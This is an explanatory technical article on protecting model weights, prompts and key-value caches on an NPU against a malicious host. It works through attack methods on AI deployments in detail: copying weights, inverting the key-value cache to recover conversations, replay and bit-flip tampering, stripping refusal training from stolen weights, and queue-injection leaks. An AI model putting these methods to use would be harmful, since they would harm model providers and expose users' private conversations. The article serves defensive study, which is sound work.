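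The NPU could instead decrypt into a separate region that the host has never been able to reach. Two full copies of Llama 3 8B would take 34.8 GB, more than the 910A's 32 GB, but the NPU could receive the ciphertext in pieces through a small shared buffer. The H100 similarly fetches ciphertext from a bounce buffer in the host's memory and stores the plaintext in protected GPU memory.

With a permanently private region, the NPU no longer has to withdraw the host's access after each delivery, but it still needs a boundary that the host cannot move. On the 910A, a region would stay private only if the NPU took control of the mappings away from the host's runtime. Both approaches therefore require that the NPU be able to block the host's access.

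### Defining the window

The exposure window is the time during which a region of memory holds plaintext and the host can still reach it. For a region *r*, let *P*(*r*) be the set of times at which *r* holds secret plaintext, and let *H*(*r*) be the set of times at which the host can reach *r* by any route. The exposure window is their overlap:

*E*(*r*) = *P*(*r*) ∩ *H*(*r*)

Confidentiality requires the exposure window *E*(*r*) to be empty for every region *r*. Even a short window is insufficient in principle, because the host may need only one read.

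*P*(*r*) begins with the first decrypted byte, while the rest of the region is still ciphertext, and ends when the NPU has encrypted or overwritten the last byte. Marking the memory as free does not end it, because the old contents remain.

*H*(*r*) ends only when the NPU has closed every route to the region, cleared any cached translations and dealt with transfers already under way. The NPU must therefore finish these steps before decryption begins, and the host must not regain access until the plaintext is gone.

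The condition applies to regions of memory as well as to the original files. If the NPU copies M2 from a locked region into one that the host can reach, the destination has its own exposure window. Intermediate results also need protection if someone could work out the prompt or the weights from them.

Protection against tampering involves a slightly different interval. An authentication tag reveals only changes that the host makes before the NPU checks the tag. The host must therefore lose write access before the check begins and not regain it until the NPU has finished using the data.

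### Weights, inputs and outputs

The host sometimes has a legitimate reason to access some regions of NPU memory. The table shows when each region holds plaintext under GuardAIn's design and when the host needs access to it.

| Region | Plaintext appears | Plaintext ends | Host needs access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and operator binaries | When the NPU decrypts the model | When the NPU erases them at the end of the session | To deliver the encrypted model |
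| Input | When the NPU decrypts each request | When the NPU overwrites the input with zeros | To deliver each encrypted request |
| Workspace | During the computation | When the NPU erases it | Never during the session |
| Output | When the computation first writes to the region | When the NPU encrypts the result | To collect the encrypted result |

GuardAIn locks and decrypts the weights once and keeps them locked until the host unloads the model or the NPU resets. This makes them simple to schedule but leaves them in plaintext for a long time. A single lapse during that time could expose the whole model.

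An input is in plaintext only while the NPU handles the request, but the memory region that holds it changes state each time. The host delivers ciphertext, loses access to the region during the computation, and regains access after the NPU has overwritten the prompt. The service has to carry out this sequence correctly for every request.

The NPU writes plaintext directly to the output region, which never receives ciphertext from outside, so the host must lose access before the computation starts, while the region is still empty. Otherwise, the host could read the result before the NPU encrypts it, and network encryption would not prevent this. GuardAIn therefore locks the input and output regions together before each computation. Afterwards, it encrypts the output with the data provider's key, clears the input and unlocks both regions.

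The workspace holds the computation's intermediate results, which depend on both the prompt and the weights. It is easy to overlook because neither provider supplied its contents. A language model also normally keeps a key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so the NPU does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with the conversation and contains information about all of it. GuardAIn keeps both the weights and the operators' workspace locked for the whole session.

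### How quickly the host could copy a model

Llama 3 8B illustrates how much time an attacker would need. Dhar and colleagues list its size as 17.4 GB with 16-bit numbers. Their AI CPUs decrypted 6.1 GB per second in 1 KB chunks, but only about 1.6 GB per second in larger chunks. Decrypting the model would therefore take 2.9 to 10.9 seconds.

Copying the model would take 1.1 seconds over PCIe 4.0 with eight lanes, which You and colleagues list at 15.8 GB per second, and 0.28 seconds over PCIe 5.0 with sixteen lanes, which they list at 63 GB per second. Real transfers rarely reach the link's full rate, but even at half the slower rate the copy would take 2.2 seconds, still less than the fastest decryption.

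The host could therefore copy the weights as quickly as the NPU decrypted them. By the time the NPU decrypted the last block, the host could already have copied almost all the earlier blocks, so locking the memory then would protect very little.

Starting to lock and decrypt at the same time would not be safe either. With memory divided into 4 KB pages, Dhar and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to change the mappings for Llama 2 7B, a slightly smaller model. Using 1 GB pages cut this to about 15 microseconds per page. However fast the change is, a page is exposed if it becomes plaintext before the NPU has removed its mapping.

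Slowing the link would not solve the problem, because the weights remain in plaintext after decryption. A host reading only 0.2 MB per second would still have the whole model after a day. A bandwidth limit may give the operator more time to notice the theft, but in this threat model the operator may be the one stealing the weights.

Prompts are available for less time, but they are small. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, takes 8 KB. The assumed link could carry it in about half a microsecond, plus setup time. A Llama model usually takes seconds to produce an answer, which leaves plenty of time to copy the prompt.

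### Decrypting one layer at a time

A designer might try to limit the exposure by decrypting only the layer that the NPU needs next and erasing it after use. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so each would take up about 0.54 GB if the weights were divided evenly. The NPU would need 0.09 seconds to decrypt one layer at GuardAIn's fastest rate, and the host could copy the decrypted layer over the assumed link in 0.03 seconds.

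Keeping only one layer decrypted at a time would help against an attacker who could take only one snapshot of the memory, since the snapshot would contain about 1/32 of the model in plaintext. It would not stop a host that kept reading the memory, because each of the 32 layers has to be in plaintext at some point during a full pass. If the host missed a layer, it could start another request to capture it.

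Some models divide each layer into several "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Processing a single token would then expose only part of the model, but a host that sent varied prompts could collect the other experts over time.

The method would also be slow because the NPU would have to decrypt all the weights again on every pass, which adds at least 2.9 seconds per token if the AI CPUs do the work. GuardAIn decrypts the model only once per session because it keeps the decrypted model locked in memory. Layer-by-layer decryption can reduce how much plaintext is present at any one time, but the host must still lose access to each layer before the NPU decrypts it.

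### Public weights with private prompts

Anyone can download Llama 3's original weights, so a user who runs that model may need to keep only the prompt and the answer secret. In that case, the host can read the weights without harming confidentiality, but it must not be able to change them, because altered weights could produce false answers.

Locking only the input and output regions would not be enough in this case. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers from a fixed table. If the weights are public, so is the table, and a host that reads these numbers can look up the tokens they represent.

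Later intermediate results are harder to reverse but still reveal a great deal. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) tested a system in which the user's own computer runs the first layers and sends the results to a cloud GPU. An attacker who saw those results could recover about 59% of the tokens after two layers and about 35% after eight. The test used data sent over a network, but a host with access to the NPU's workspace could read the same kind of data. It could also read the results of the earliest layers, which Cunningham's system keeps on the user's computer.

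Homomorphic encryption is best suited to models with public weights, because the server can hold those weights in plaintext without revealing a secret. A user who can wait hours for an answer could use it without trusting the NPU to protect the prompt. For an ordinary chatbot, there must still be no time when the prompt, workspace or output is exposed.

### A host that can only read

A host that can read NPU memory but cannot write to it or send commands can still steal the model, although it cannot corrupt an answer. The confidentiality requirement stays the same, because the definition of the exposure window does not depend on whether the host can make changes.

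Prompts would be harder for such a host to capture than weights. The host could not start the computation itself or choose where the runtime put the data, so it might have to read the memory repeatedly until a prompt appeared.

Authenticated encryption would not detect the theft, because reading the weights changes neither the ciphertext nor its tag. The user would still receive the correct answer, and the model provider might never learn that the host had copied the weights. Locking the memory afterwards would not remove the host's copy.

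## What the host can read during the window

While the NPU answers a request, its memory holds six kinds of plaintext. The host can use some of them directly, such as the prompt, which is a list of token numbers that anyone with the model's vocabulary file can turn back into text. Others reveal something only after further computation. The table gives the typical lifetime of each kind for a service that does not lock its memory.

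| Contents | What they reveal | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model itself | As long as the service runs |
| Operator binaries | How the provider's code carries out each operation | As long as the service runs |
| Prompt tokens | The user's text | Until something overwrites them, often after the answer |
| Key-value cache | The whole conversation, after some computation | As long as the conversation, or longer if the service saves it for reuse |
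| Activations (numbers passed between layers) | Part of the prompt, after some computation | Often milliseconds, until another layer reuses the space |
| Output before encryption | The answer and the alternatives the model considered | Until the NPU encrypts or overwrites it |

### Reading the weights

Weights are the easiest target because they stay in one place for so long. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) extracted them from a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer whose main processor and accelerators share one memory. Naskar loaded three small models in PyTorch: ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, which classify images, and DistilBERT-Tiny, which processes text. Without exploiting any flaw, an attacker with root access used the accelerator's own driver to find the weights in physical memory, then read them from there. Every weight matched PyTorch's copy byte for byte.

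The weights belonged to models running on the Jetson's GPU, not on its separate neural accelerator, and the test did not cover prompts or activations. The models were small by current standards (ResNet-18 was 46.8 MB), but a larger model would mainly take longer to copy. The attack was easy because the driver supplied the addresses, and a malicious host controls the same driver. Naskar's proposed defence would keep plaintext weights out of the shared memory.

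Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, read the weights of language models on a separate card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The attacker, an ordinary user who shared the GPU with the victim, used Rowhammer to corrupt an entry in its own page table. It could then rewrite its mappings and reach all of the GPU's memory. The researchers assumed that the memory's error correction was off, which was the default for such cards at two cloud providers they checked.

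Copying about 16 GB took 1.5 minutes. Lin and colleagues then calculated three statistics for each layer (the mean, the standard deviation and the share of zeros) and compared them with those of four known models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. This took about 15 minutes. All seven fine-tuned or republished versions they tested scored highest against their own family. The margin was sometimes small. For example, the Mistral versions scored 1.00 against Mistral and 0.94 against Llama 2. The team identified the model families but did not rebuild a working model from the copied memory.

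A malicious host would not need Rowhammer to read GPU memory. Lin and colleagues define a privileged party on the GPU as one with the powers of the host's kernel driver, including access to any GPU memory. An administrator of the host already has those powers, which their attacker had to gain. Error correction repairs flipped bits but does not restrict reading, so it would not stop the administrator.

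### Turning raw memory back into a model

A copy of the memory is a long string of bytes. To rebuild a model from it, an attacker must know where each tensor (array of numbers) begins and ends, how its numbers are encoded, and how its rows and columns are arranged. Reading 8-bit weights as 16-bit numbers, for example, would produce nonsense. The attacker also needs code that connects the layers in the right order.

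*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) recovered 30 models from main memory and GPU memory with 100% accuracy and ran them again in a live process. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) later pointed out that such extraction techniques leave out the model's own code, which is needed to reuse it. This omission matters little for a standard architecture, whose code is public, but more for a model with unusual layers.

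An attacker can look for some of the missing code in the operator binaries. On the 910A, each binary contains a header, a table of the names used in the program, and compiled instructions for the AI Cores. An attacker would learn little from a standard matrix multiplication, but a provider may have written its own faster routines. Lin and colleagues found that compiled programs on their NVIDIA card occupy separate 2 MB pages and often end in a recognisable run of empty instructions. An attacker could use that pattern to find the programs in a memory copy.

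A malicious host has much less to work out because its runtime chose the address of every tensor and binary. In GuardAIn, the host also receives the layer descriptions unencrypted, since it needs them to build the task list. The model provider can replace the layer names with random strings, but Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the model's structure remains visible.

In *CLOAKLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) studied an attacker who had no record of where the tensors were, such as someone who taps the PCIe link or reads GPU memory from a neighbouring machine. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct input and output to check guesses against. By default, PyTorch places weights in long, unbroken runs, and 91% of Llama 3.1 8B's address ranges corresponded to adjacent pages of physical memory. The attacker could therefore treat each run as one piece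 and try the pieces in different orders until the model produced the known output. Jain and colleagues rebuilt models of up to 11 GB this way in about eight hours.

The defence, CloakLM, moves the 2 MB pages to random physical locations and updates the page table to match. Virtual addresses stay the same, so the model runs as before. This cut the share of contiguous ranges from 91% to 2.4% and made the same attack impractical to complete within eight hours for models of about 64 MB or larger.

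A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers fills 16 pages, which can be arranged in 16! (about 21 trillion) orders. A cleverer attacker might not need to try them all, since statistics like those in GPUBreach could suggest which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues concede that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence, and say it aims to make theft harder.

CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with dummy traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. The defense slows startup, adding about 1.1 seconds of loading per gigabyte. Reshuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU each time. CloakLM measured no slowdown in the model's answers between reshuffles.

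None of this protects against the attacker in GuardAIn's threat model. CloakLM trusts the host's operating system and drivers, and Jain and colleagues state that anyone who can read the page mappings can defeat it. On the 910A, the host's runtime normally writes those mappings. Shuffling pages would also do little to protect prompts, which usually fit in a single page.

### Prompts, activations and outputs

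A prompt gets little protection from being in memory only briefly. Lin and colleagues also tried to steal a cryptographic key that remained in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. They narrowed the search to about 100 pages, copied data from those pages while the victim's program ran, and recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. A prompt usually stays in memory much longer than that, and whoever controls the host already knows where and when to look.

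Activations disappear quickly because each layer's results overwrite those of earlier layers. A host that copies them in time can still recover part of the prompt, as Cunningham showed in a test on early-layer activations.

The output includes scores for all possible next tokens, which the user doesn't see, so the host could learn which alternatives the model rated highly. A host that missed the output could still look for the answer in the key-value cache, which also covers the tokens the model has generated.

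### Rebuilding a conversation from the key-value cache

The key-value cache contains two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. If *xᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents token *i* when it enters a layer's attention step, then

*kᵢ* = *xᵢW*ₖ*Rᵢ* and *vᵢ* = *xᵢW*ᵥ

where *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are weight matrices and *Rᵢ* encodes the token's position. The cache therefore depends directly on the text. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, tested three ways for an attacker to recover that text, using 1,000 samples from real conversations with chatbots.

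The simplest method recovers *xᵢ* by multiplying *vᵢ* by the inverse of *W*ᵥ, if one exists. In the first layer, *xᵢ* identifies the token. This method worked almost perfectly on the first layer of the original LLaMA-7B but failed on deeper layers, where *xᵢ* already includes information from earlier tokens. It also failed on most newer models, which save memory by using non-square matrices that have no unique inverse.

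In the second method, the attacker guesses one token at a time. The attacker runs a copy of the model on its own machine, tries a possible next token, and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. The right token's entry is unusually close to the stolen entry, while the distances for wrong tokens vary widely. The attacker keeps the right token and and moves on to the next, using only one layer of the cache. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the search took an average of 2.2 seconds per layer when the attacker tried only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary.

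The attack's success depends on how closely the attacker's copy matches the model that produced the cache. The table shows the similarity between the recovered and original text as a BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model that produced the cache | Attacker's copy | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | The original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
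| Llama 2 7B | LLaMA-7B, a different model | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These results are for an attacker who first fed the model known text to learn how close a correct guess should come. Without that preparation, scores for an identical copy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.65 to 0.87.

In the third method, the attacker loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds an instruction to repeat the previous content. This requires every layer of the cache. The average score was 0.58, which usually means the output gives the gist of the conversation but not the exact wording.

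An attacker who controls the host may be able to get everything the second method needs from the NPU, because the weights and the cache are in the same memory. Locking only the weights might not protect the conversation, since many services run fine-tuned versions of public models. Llama 3 8B's cache takes up 4 KB per token in each layer, so one layer of a 2,000-token conversation is about 8 MB. Copying it would take about half a millisecond over the slower PCIe link assumed earlier.

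Luo and colleagues write that the cache is so large that high-throughput services deliberately move it off the NPU to unprotected memory or shared storage, usually in plaintext. Locking the NPU's memory does not protect those copies.

### Data left behind after a session

Lin and colleagues cite attacks dating back to 2014 that recovered web pages and model outputs from leftover GPU data. One of these, LeftoverLocals (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), let one program read another's chatbot responses from data left in the GPU's local memory, a small working area on the chip.

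More recent evidence shows how hard it is to erase every copy. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. They put a unique marker in each prompt, had twelve users take turns on the same running server, and then searched a snapshot of its memory. They found 110 copies of prompts from 11 of the 12 users.

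Most of these copies were by-products of ordinary processing. The server copied each prompt when reading the request, adding formatting and moving the growing text into larger blocks of memory. It then released the old blocks without clearing them. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote a patch that erased some of these blocks and the key-value cache. This reduced the number of copies to 78, but prompts from 11 users were still readable because the patch missed some of the places where prompts ended up. Erasing the cache had little effect on speed, changing the average response time by less than 0.6%.

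The test examined only the host's main memory, so it does not show that NPUs retain old prompts. The traces remained on the host even when part of the model ran on a GPU. GuardAIn avoids this leak because the user's browser tokenizes and encrypts the prompt before sending it, so the host has only encrypted copies. The NPU still has to erase every plaintext copy in its own memory before the host regains access, because clearing the input region would achieve little if the conversation remained in the key-value cache.

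### Stolen weights and leaked prompts

A leaked prompt can seriously harm the person who wrote it and anyone else it mentions. A user can change a leaked password but can't make a leaked medical history secret again. Still, the damage from one prompt is limited to what that prompt says.

Jain and colleagues note that a thief can reuse a stolen model, fine-tune it or offer it as a competing service at almost no extra cost. A single GPU can be enough to hold the model. According to Dhar and colleagues' figures, Llama 3 8B fits on a 24 GB workstation card, and an 8-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model fits on one 80 GB A100. The provider cannot revoke a stolen model the way it can replace a stolen encryption key, because the copies run on somebody else's machines.

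The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them. Training can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can change them. Lin and colleagues cite an attack that flipped bits in a language model's weights to make it answer requests it should refuse. A thief with a private copy would not need Rowhammer to make such changes and could test as many as necessary. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the harm could therefore extend far beyond the company that lost it.

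The comparison changes if the host keeps its access. A host that reads every prompt for a month exposes everyone who used the service in that time, rather than the one user exposed by a single prompt. Leftover data can also expose people whose sessions ended before the attacker arrived. An attacker that has stolen a model's exact weights can use them to reconstruct conversations from any key-value cache it later obtains from a service running the same model.

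## What the host can change, and what it can order the NPU to do

A host that can write to NPU memory can change the answers the service gives to everyone. A host that can neither read nor write the weights may still control the task queue, which it can use to order the NPU to copy the weights to a location an accomplice can read.

### Direct writes

A very small change can ruin a model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory.

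One bit can matter so much because of how the 910A stores numbers. Its native 16-bit format has a sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, so flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768. If this happens to M2[*k*,*j*], the error spreads to column *j* of M3, in every row *i* where M1[*i*,*k*] is not zero. The next layer then takes those values as input.

Users would soon notice widespread damage to the model, but a host that has already copied the weights can make a subtler change. It can fine-tune its copy until the model gives different answers on one subject, then write the altered weights over the originals in NPU memory. The model would otherwise behave normally, and the change would affect every user until the service reloaded the weights.

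Changing an input or an output affects only one request but takes less skill. The host can add a sentence to the prompt before the NPU processes it, or replace the answer before the NPU encrypts it. Either way, the user receives a properly encrypted answer that the model would not have given to the original prompt.

Operator binaries are the most dangerous target because they have access to the prompt, the weights and the workspace. A modified multiplication program could copy M2 somewhere else while still computing the correct M3, so the user couldn't detect the change from the answer.

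### Encryption without authentication

A host that sees only ciphertext can still change the plaintext. In counter mode, which AES-GCM also uses, the sender derives a string of random-looking bits, *S*, from the key and a counter. The sender combines *S* with the plaintext *P* by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips each bit of *P* where *S* has a 1:

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*

The receiver applies *S* again to recover *P*. If the host replaces *C* with *C* ⊕ *D*, the receiver instead gets

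(*C* ⊕ *D*) ⊕ *S* = *P* ⊕ *D*

Flipping any bit in the ciphertext therefore flips the same bit in the plaintext. The host can do this without knowing the key or *P*. If it knows *P*, perhaps because the provider fine-tuned a public model and left M2 unchanged, it can choose *D* to produce any values it wants.

AES-GCM's tag prevents undetected tampering because the host cannot compute a matching tag without the key. But a valid tag does not show that the data is current. If an NPU stores encrypted intermediate results outside the chip and later writes newer results to the same address, a host that kept the earlier ciphertext and tag can put both back, and the tag will still match. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) treats this replay attack as a separate threat from tampering.

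The usual remedy is to give each block of memory a version number that increases with every write, and to include that number when computing the block's tag. An old block then fails the check. The tag should also cover the block's address. Otherwise, the host could swap two blocks that both have valid tags, such as the weights of two layers with the same shape.

The version numbers also need protection, or the host could restore old ones along with the old data. Intel's earlier version of SGX protected them with a tree of authentication codes whose root stayed inside the processor. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, the overhead limited protected memory to 256 MB, about 1/68 the size of Llama 3 8B. Intel's later server version can encrypt up to 512 GB, but it lacks the earlier version's hardware protection against tampering and replay.

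*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a practical replay attack in which a circuit board between the processor and its memory drops chosen writes, so the processor later reads old encrypted data. The attack works against the server version of SGX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Intel's confidential VM technology, TDX. The attacker must control the server and fit the board to its DDR5 memory.

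An NPU can check for replay with less overhead than a general-purpose processor because it reads and writes memory in a predictable order. Seculator, which Shrivastava and Sarangi designed for an NPU in the same package as the main processor, uses a small circuit to calculate each block's expected version number instead of storing it. It also keeps one authentication code per layer instead of one for every 64 bytes.

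In simulations of image-recognition networks with up to 143 million parameters, a design similar to the earlier SGX ran 32% slower than an unprotected NPU. Seculator was 16% faster than the closest competing design, which was 22% slower than the unprotected NPU. Seculator's check on a layer's results can finish only after the next layer has read all of them. By then the NPU has computed with data that might be false, so it must withhold the final answer until the check succeeds.

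GuardAIn uses tags to protect the model and the prompts on their way in, then relies on locking to keep the host out of the memory. It does not tag every block that the NPU writes during a computation.

New keys for each session prevent the host from replaying messages from an earlier one. Within a session, however, the host might deliver an old encrypted prompt again, since its tag would still be valid. The host could not read the answer, but the user would receive a reply to the wrong question. Numbering each request and answer would let the NPU and the user's browser detect the replay, but Dhar and colleagues do not describe a counter on individual requests.

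### From the check to the last use

If the host can write to a region after the tag check, the NPU may use data it never checked. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

For a region *r*, let *W*(*r*) be the set of times at which the host can write to it by any route. Let *c*(*r*) be the time when the check begins and *u*(*r*) the time when the NPU last uses the data. The check is reliable only if

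*W*(*r*) ∩ [*c*(*r*), *u*(*r*)] = ∅

The interval begins when the check starts because the host could otherwise change a part that the NPU had already read. For weights, it lasts until the session ends, since the NPU rereads M2 for every token. A service that verifies its weights at startup and then runs for a month has to keep them unwritable throughout. The same applies to operator binaries.

The task queue also has to be protected from writes by the host, because the task scheduler reads it once to check the tasks and again to run them. If the host could edit an entry between the two reads, the NPU would run a task that the scheduler hadn't checked.

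Intermediate results and outputs have no tag when the NPU first writes them, so the host must be unable to write to the memory that holds them from the moment the computation starts using that memory. The restriction on output memory ends when the NPU has encrypted the output and computed its tag.

Rechecking the weights every few minutes would not be enough. The host decides when to submit each request, so it could alter M2 for one request and restore the original before the next check.

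### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed how an attacker could alter a model after the usual checks. Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA to show how a compromised server could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

The attacker needs considerable access. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, reports that the attack starts from the server's baseboard management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, and works only if certain protective settings are off. With those settings off, an attacker with access to the DPU can read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

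*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two effects that the researchers demonstrated. In one, they changed a model's weights remotely and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

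*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the company's report, which calls the underlying problem an "integrity gap" between the model the operator loaded and the state in memory that produces the answers. This is the same flaw as leaving a region writable after checking it. The report also warns that a small change could bias a coding model towards writing insecure software, such as programs with weaker checks on security certificates. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) names the host machine as the easiest target.

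Eclypsium sells security products for this kind of infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. However, NVIDIA took part in the work, and two independent hardware security experts who reviewed it for CNN found it credible. The demonstration used an NVIDIA platform, though Eclypsium says the method could apply to other hardware. It shows what an attacker already inside the server can do, but doesn't cover how an outsider would get in.

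According to 何, NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That answer is adequate for an honest operator who keeps the protections on, but in GuardAIn's threat model the operator is the attacker and can turn off any protection the host controls.

### An output region on top of the weights

Locking NPU memory stops the host from reading or changing M2 directly. The NPU still has access, though, and it takes instructions from the host, so the host can try to use it as a confused deputy, much as a hypervisor might use a device against a confidential VM. Dhar and colleagues describe two such attacks.

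One attack exploits the host's role in assigning memory. In the matrix example, the host normally reserves address 0xf5 for the result M3. It could instead declare an output region that starts at 0xf3, where M2 is stored, and is the same size as M2.

If M2 is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers, it takes up about 33.6 MB. For a single token, M1 has one row and M3 is about 8 KB. The multiplication writes M3 over the start of M2, but about 99.98% of the declared output region still contains weights. The NPU then encrypts the whole region with the data provider's key and lets the host collect it.

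The host cannot decrypt this result but the data provider can, so the attack needs a colluding data provider. One may be easy to find, because the cloud provider could sign up as a customer of the service it hosts.

GuardAIn's defence is to forbid the reuse of allocated memory. The NPU's memory manager, which runs on the card's control processor, records every allocated region and the direction in which data may move between it and the host. It rejects requests to place an output in a region that already holds the model, the input or intermediate results.

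For the rule to work, the memory manager has to compare whole regions. A region of *m* bytes starting at *a* overlaps one of *n* bytes starting at *b* whenever

*a* < *b* + *n* and *b* < *a* + *m*

A check that compares only starting addresses would miss an output region that begins just before M2 and runs into it. The host must also be unable to free M2's region and immediately reserve it again as an output, so GuardAIn requires the NPU to encrypt or erase a region before unlocking it.

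Two virtual addresses can refer to the same physical memory, and on the 910A the host's runtime manages the NPU's page table. If the memory manager compared only virtual addresses, the host might give M2 a second virtual address and declare that address as the output. To prevent this, the record of memory locations would have to use physical addresses, or the NPU would have to check the page table for duplicate mappings. Dhar and colleagues don't specify which kind of address the record contains.

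### A copy task in the queue

In the other attack, the host leaves the output region in place and, after the multiplication, adds a task that copies part of M2 from 0xf3 to 0xf5. The NPU then encrypts the contents of 0xf5 for the data provider as usual, and the colluding data provider decrypts them.

The memory rule does not prevent this, because the task needs no new allocation. Locking does not prevent it either, because the copy takes place entirely inside the NPU's memory.

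The attackers can spread the theft over many requests. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one set of 16-bit output scores is about 256 KB. If each request returned that much stolen data, the attackers would need about 68,000 requests to steal all 17.4 GB of the 8-billion-parameter model. A larger output region would reduce the number of requests.

The host could also remove tasks, change their order or make a task run a different program. GuardAIn therefore checks the list of tasks before running it. Dhar and colleagues call this check task attestation.

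### Task attestation, step by step

The model provider and the data provider each agree on a separate secret key with the NPU. Neither provider can see the other's key, and the host has neither key.

In the example, the model has three operator binaries. *B*₁ copies the inputs to the NPU, *B*₂ multiplies the matrices and *B*₃ copies the result back. The host places them at addresses 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30. Below, tag(*key*, *x*) is an authentication tag computed over *x* with that key, and ‖ joins items end to end.

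1. The model provider encrypts the weights and binaries and computes a tag for each binary, *bᵢ* = tag(model key, *Bᵢ*). It also computes a tag for the whole sequence, *s* = tag(model key, *b*₁‖*b*₂‖*b*₃), and sends *s* to the host and the data provider.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the NPU and writes the three tasks. Each task contains the start address of its binary.
3. The host sends the list of start addresses, *A* = (0x10, 0x20, 0x30), to the data provider.
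4. The data provider computes *P*₁ = tag(data key, *A*) and *P*₂ = tag(data key, *s*), and sends both to the host.
5. The host asks the NPU to run the model and supplies *P*₁. The task scheduler removes the host's access to the NPU's memory, including the task queue.
6. The task scheduler reads the start addresses from the locked queue and computes their tag with the data key. It stops if the result differs from *P*₁.
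7. The task scheduler starts a verification program on an AI CPU. This program is part of the NPU's firmware, and the host sends it *A*, *P*₁ and *P*₂.
8. The verification program checks *P*₁, goes to each address in *A*, decrypts the binary there and checks its tag.
9. It computes *s* again from the binaries' tags, applies the data key to the result and compares this with *P*₂.
10. If everything matches, the program decrypts the weights.

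The protocol requires the full list of tasks before the model runs, which suits graph mode. For training, Dhar and colleagues have the model provider compile all the stages into a single graph in advance, so the NPU can check them in the same way.

### What the checks add

The data provider computes *P*₁ over whatever list of addresses the host sends, and it cannot tell whether 0x20 is the right address for the multiplication program. *P*₁ therefore lets the NPU confirm only that the addresses in the queue are the ones the verification program will inspect, not that they are correct.

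The binaries' tags and *P*₂ then establish what is stored at those addresses. Each tag shows that the model provider produced the binary, and *P*₂ shows that the binaries form the sequence the data provider expected. The table applies these checks to several changes the host might make.

| Change by the host | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Replaces a genuine binary with its own program | The binary's tag |
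| Adds a task after the data provider has computed *P*₁ | *P*₁ |
| Includes an extra run of the genuine copy program in the list it sends to the data provider | *P*₂ |
| Runs the genuine programs in a different order | *P*₂ |
| Makes a genuine task read or write different memory | None of the three |

The last row shows a possible weakness. As Dhar and colleagues describe the protocol, the tags cover the programs and their start addresses but not the addresses of a task's inputs and workspace. If a model already contains a copy program, the expected programs could therefore run in the expected order while the copy program copied M2 instead of its intended input.

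The memory rule would catch this only if the host declared M2's own region as the output. Dhar and colleagues state that task attestation prevents the host from manipulating tasks to leak the model. For that to be true, the NPU would also need to check the other addresses, perhaps in a way the paper does not describe. The data provider does not know which addresses are correct, so it could not supply this check by tagging another list from the host. The model provider could instead specify which task's result each later task should use, and the NPU could compare the queue with that description.

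A colluding data provider makes *P*₁ weaker still, because it has the data key and can compute *P*₁ for any list. It cannot compute *P*₂ for an altered sequence, because that requires a new value of *s*, which only someone with the model key can compute. The host might instead try to queue one list and give the verification program another.

This would work if the two lists had the same tag. Authentication tags protect against people who don't have the key, but many, including AES-GCM's, do not prevent someone who has the key from finding two messages with the same tag. Dhar and colleagues use AES-GCM for encryption but do not specify the method for *P*₁. It would be simpler for the task scheduler to pass the addresses it has read from the locked queue directly to the verification program, so that the host could not supply a different list.

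GuardAIn attests the model once, during setup, and relies on locking the queue to keep new commands out. If a service reopened the queue for a later request, the NPU would have to check the full sequence again, because checking only *P*₁ would let a colluding data provider approve any new list of genuine programs.

### Faulty programs and shared NPUs

Task attestation shows that the NPU is running the model provider's programs, but not that the programs are correct. A bug in an operator binary could let an attacker copy part of the model into the output, even if every tag matched. Dhar and colleagues exclude such bugs from their threat model, so the model provider has to find them before it encrypts the binaries.

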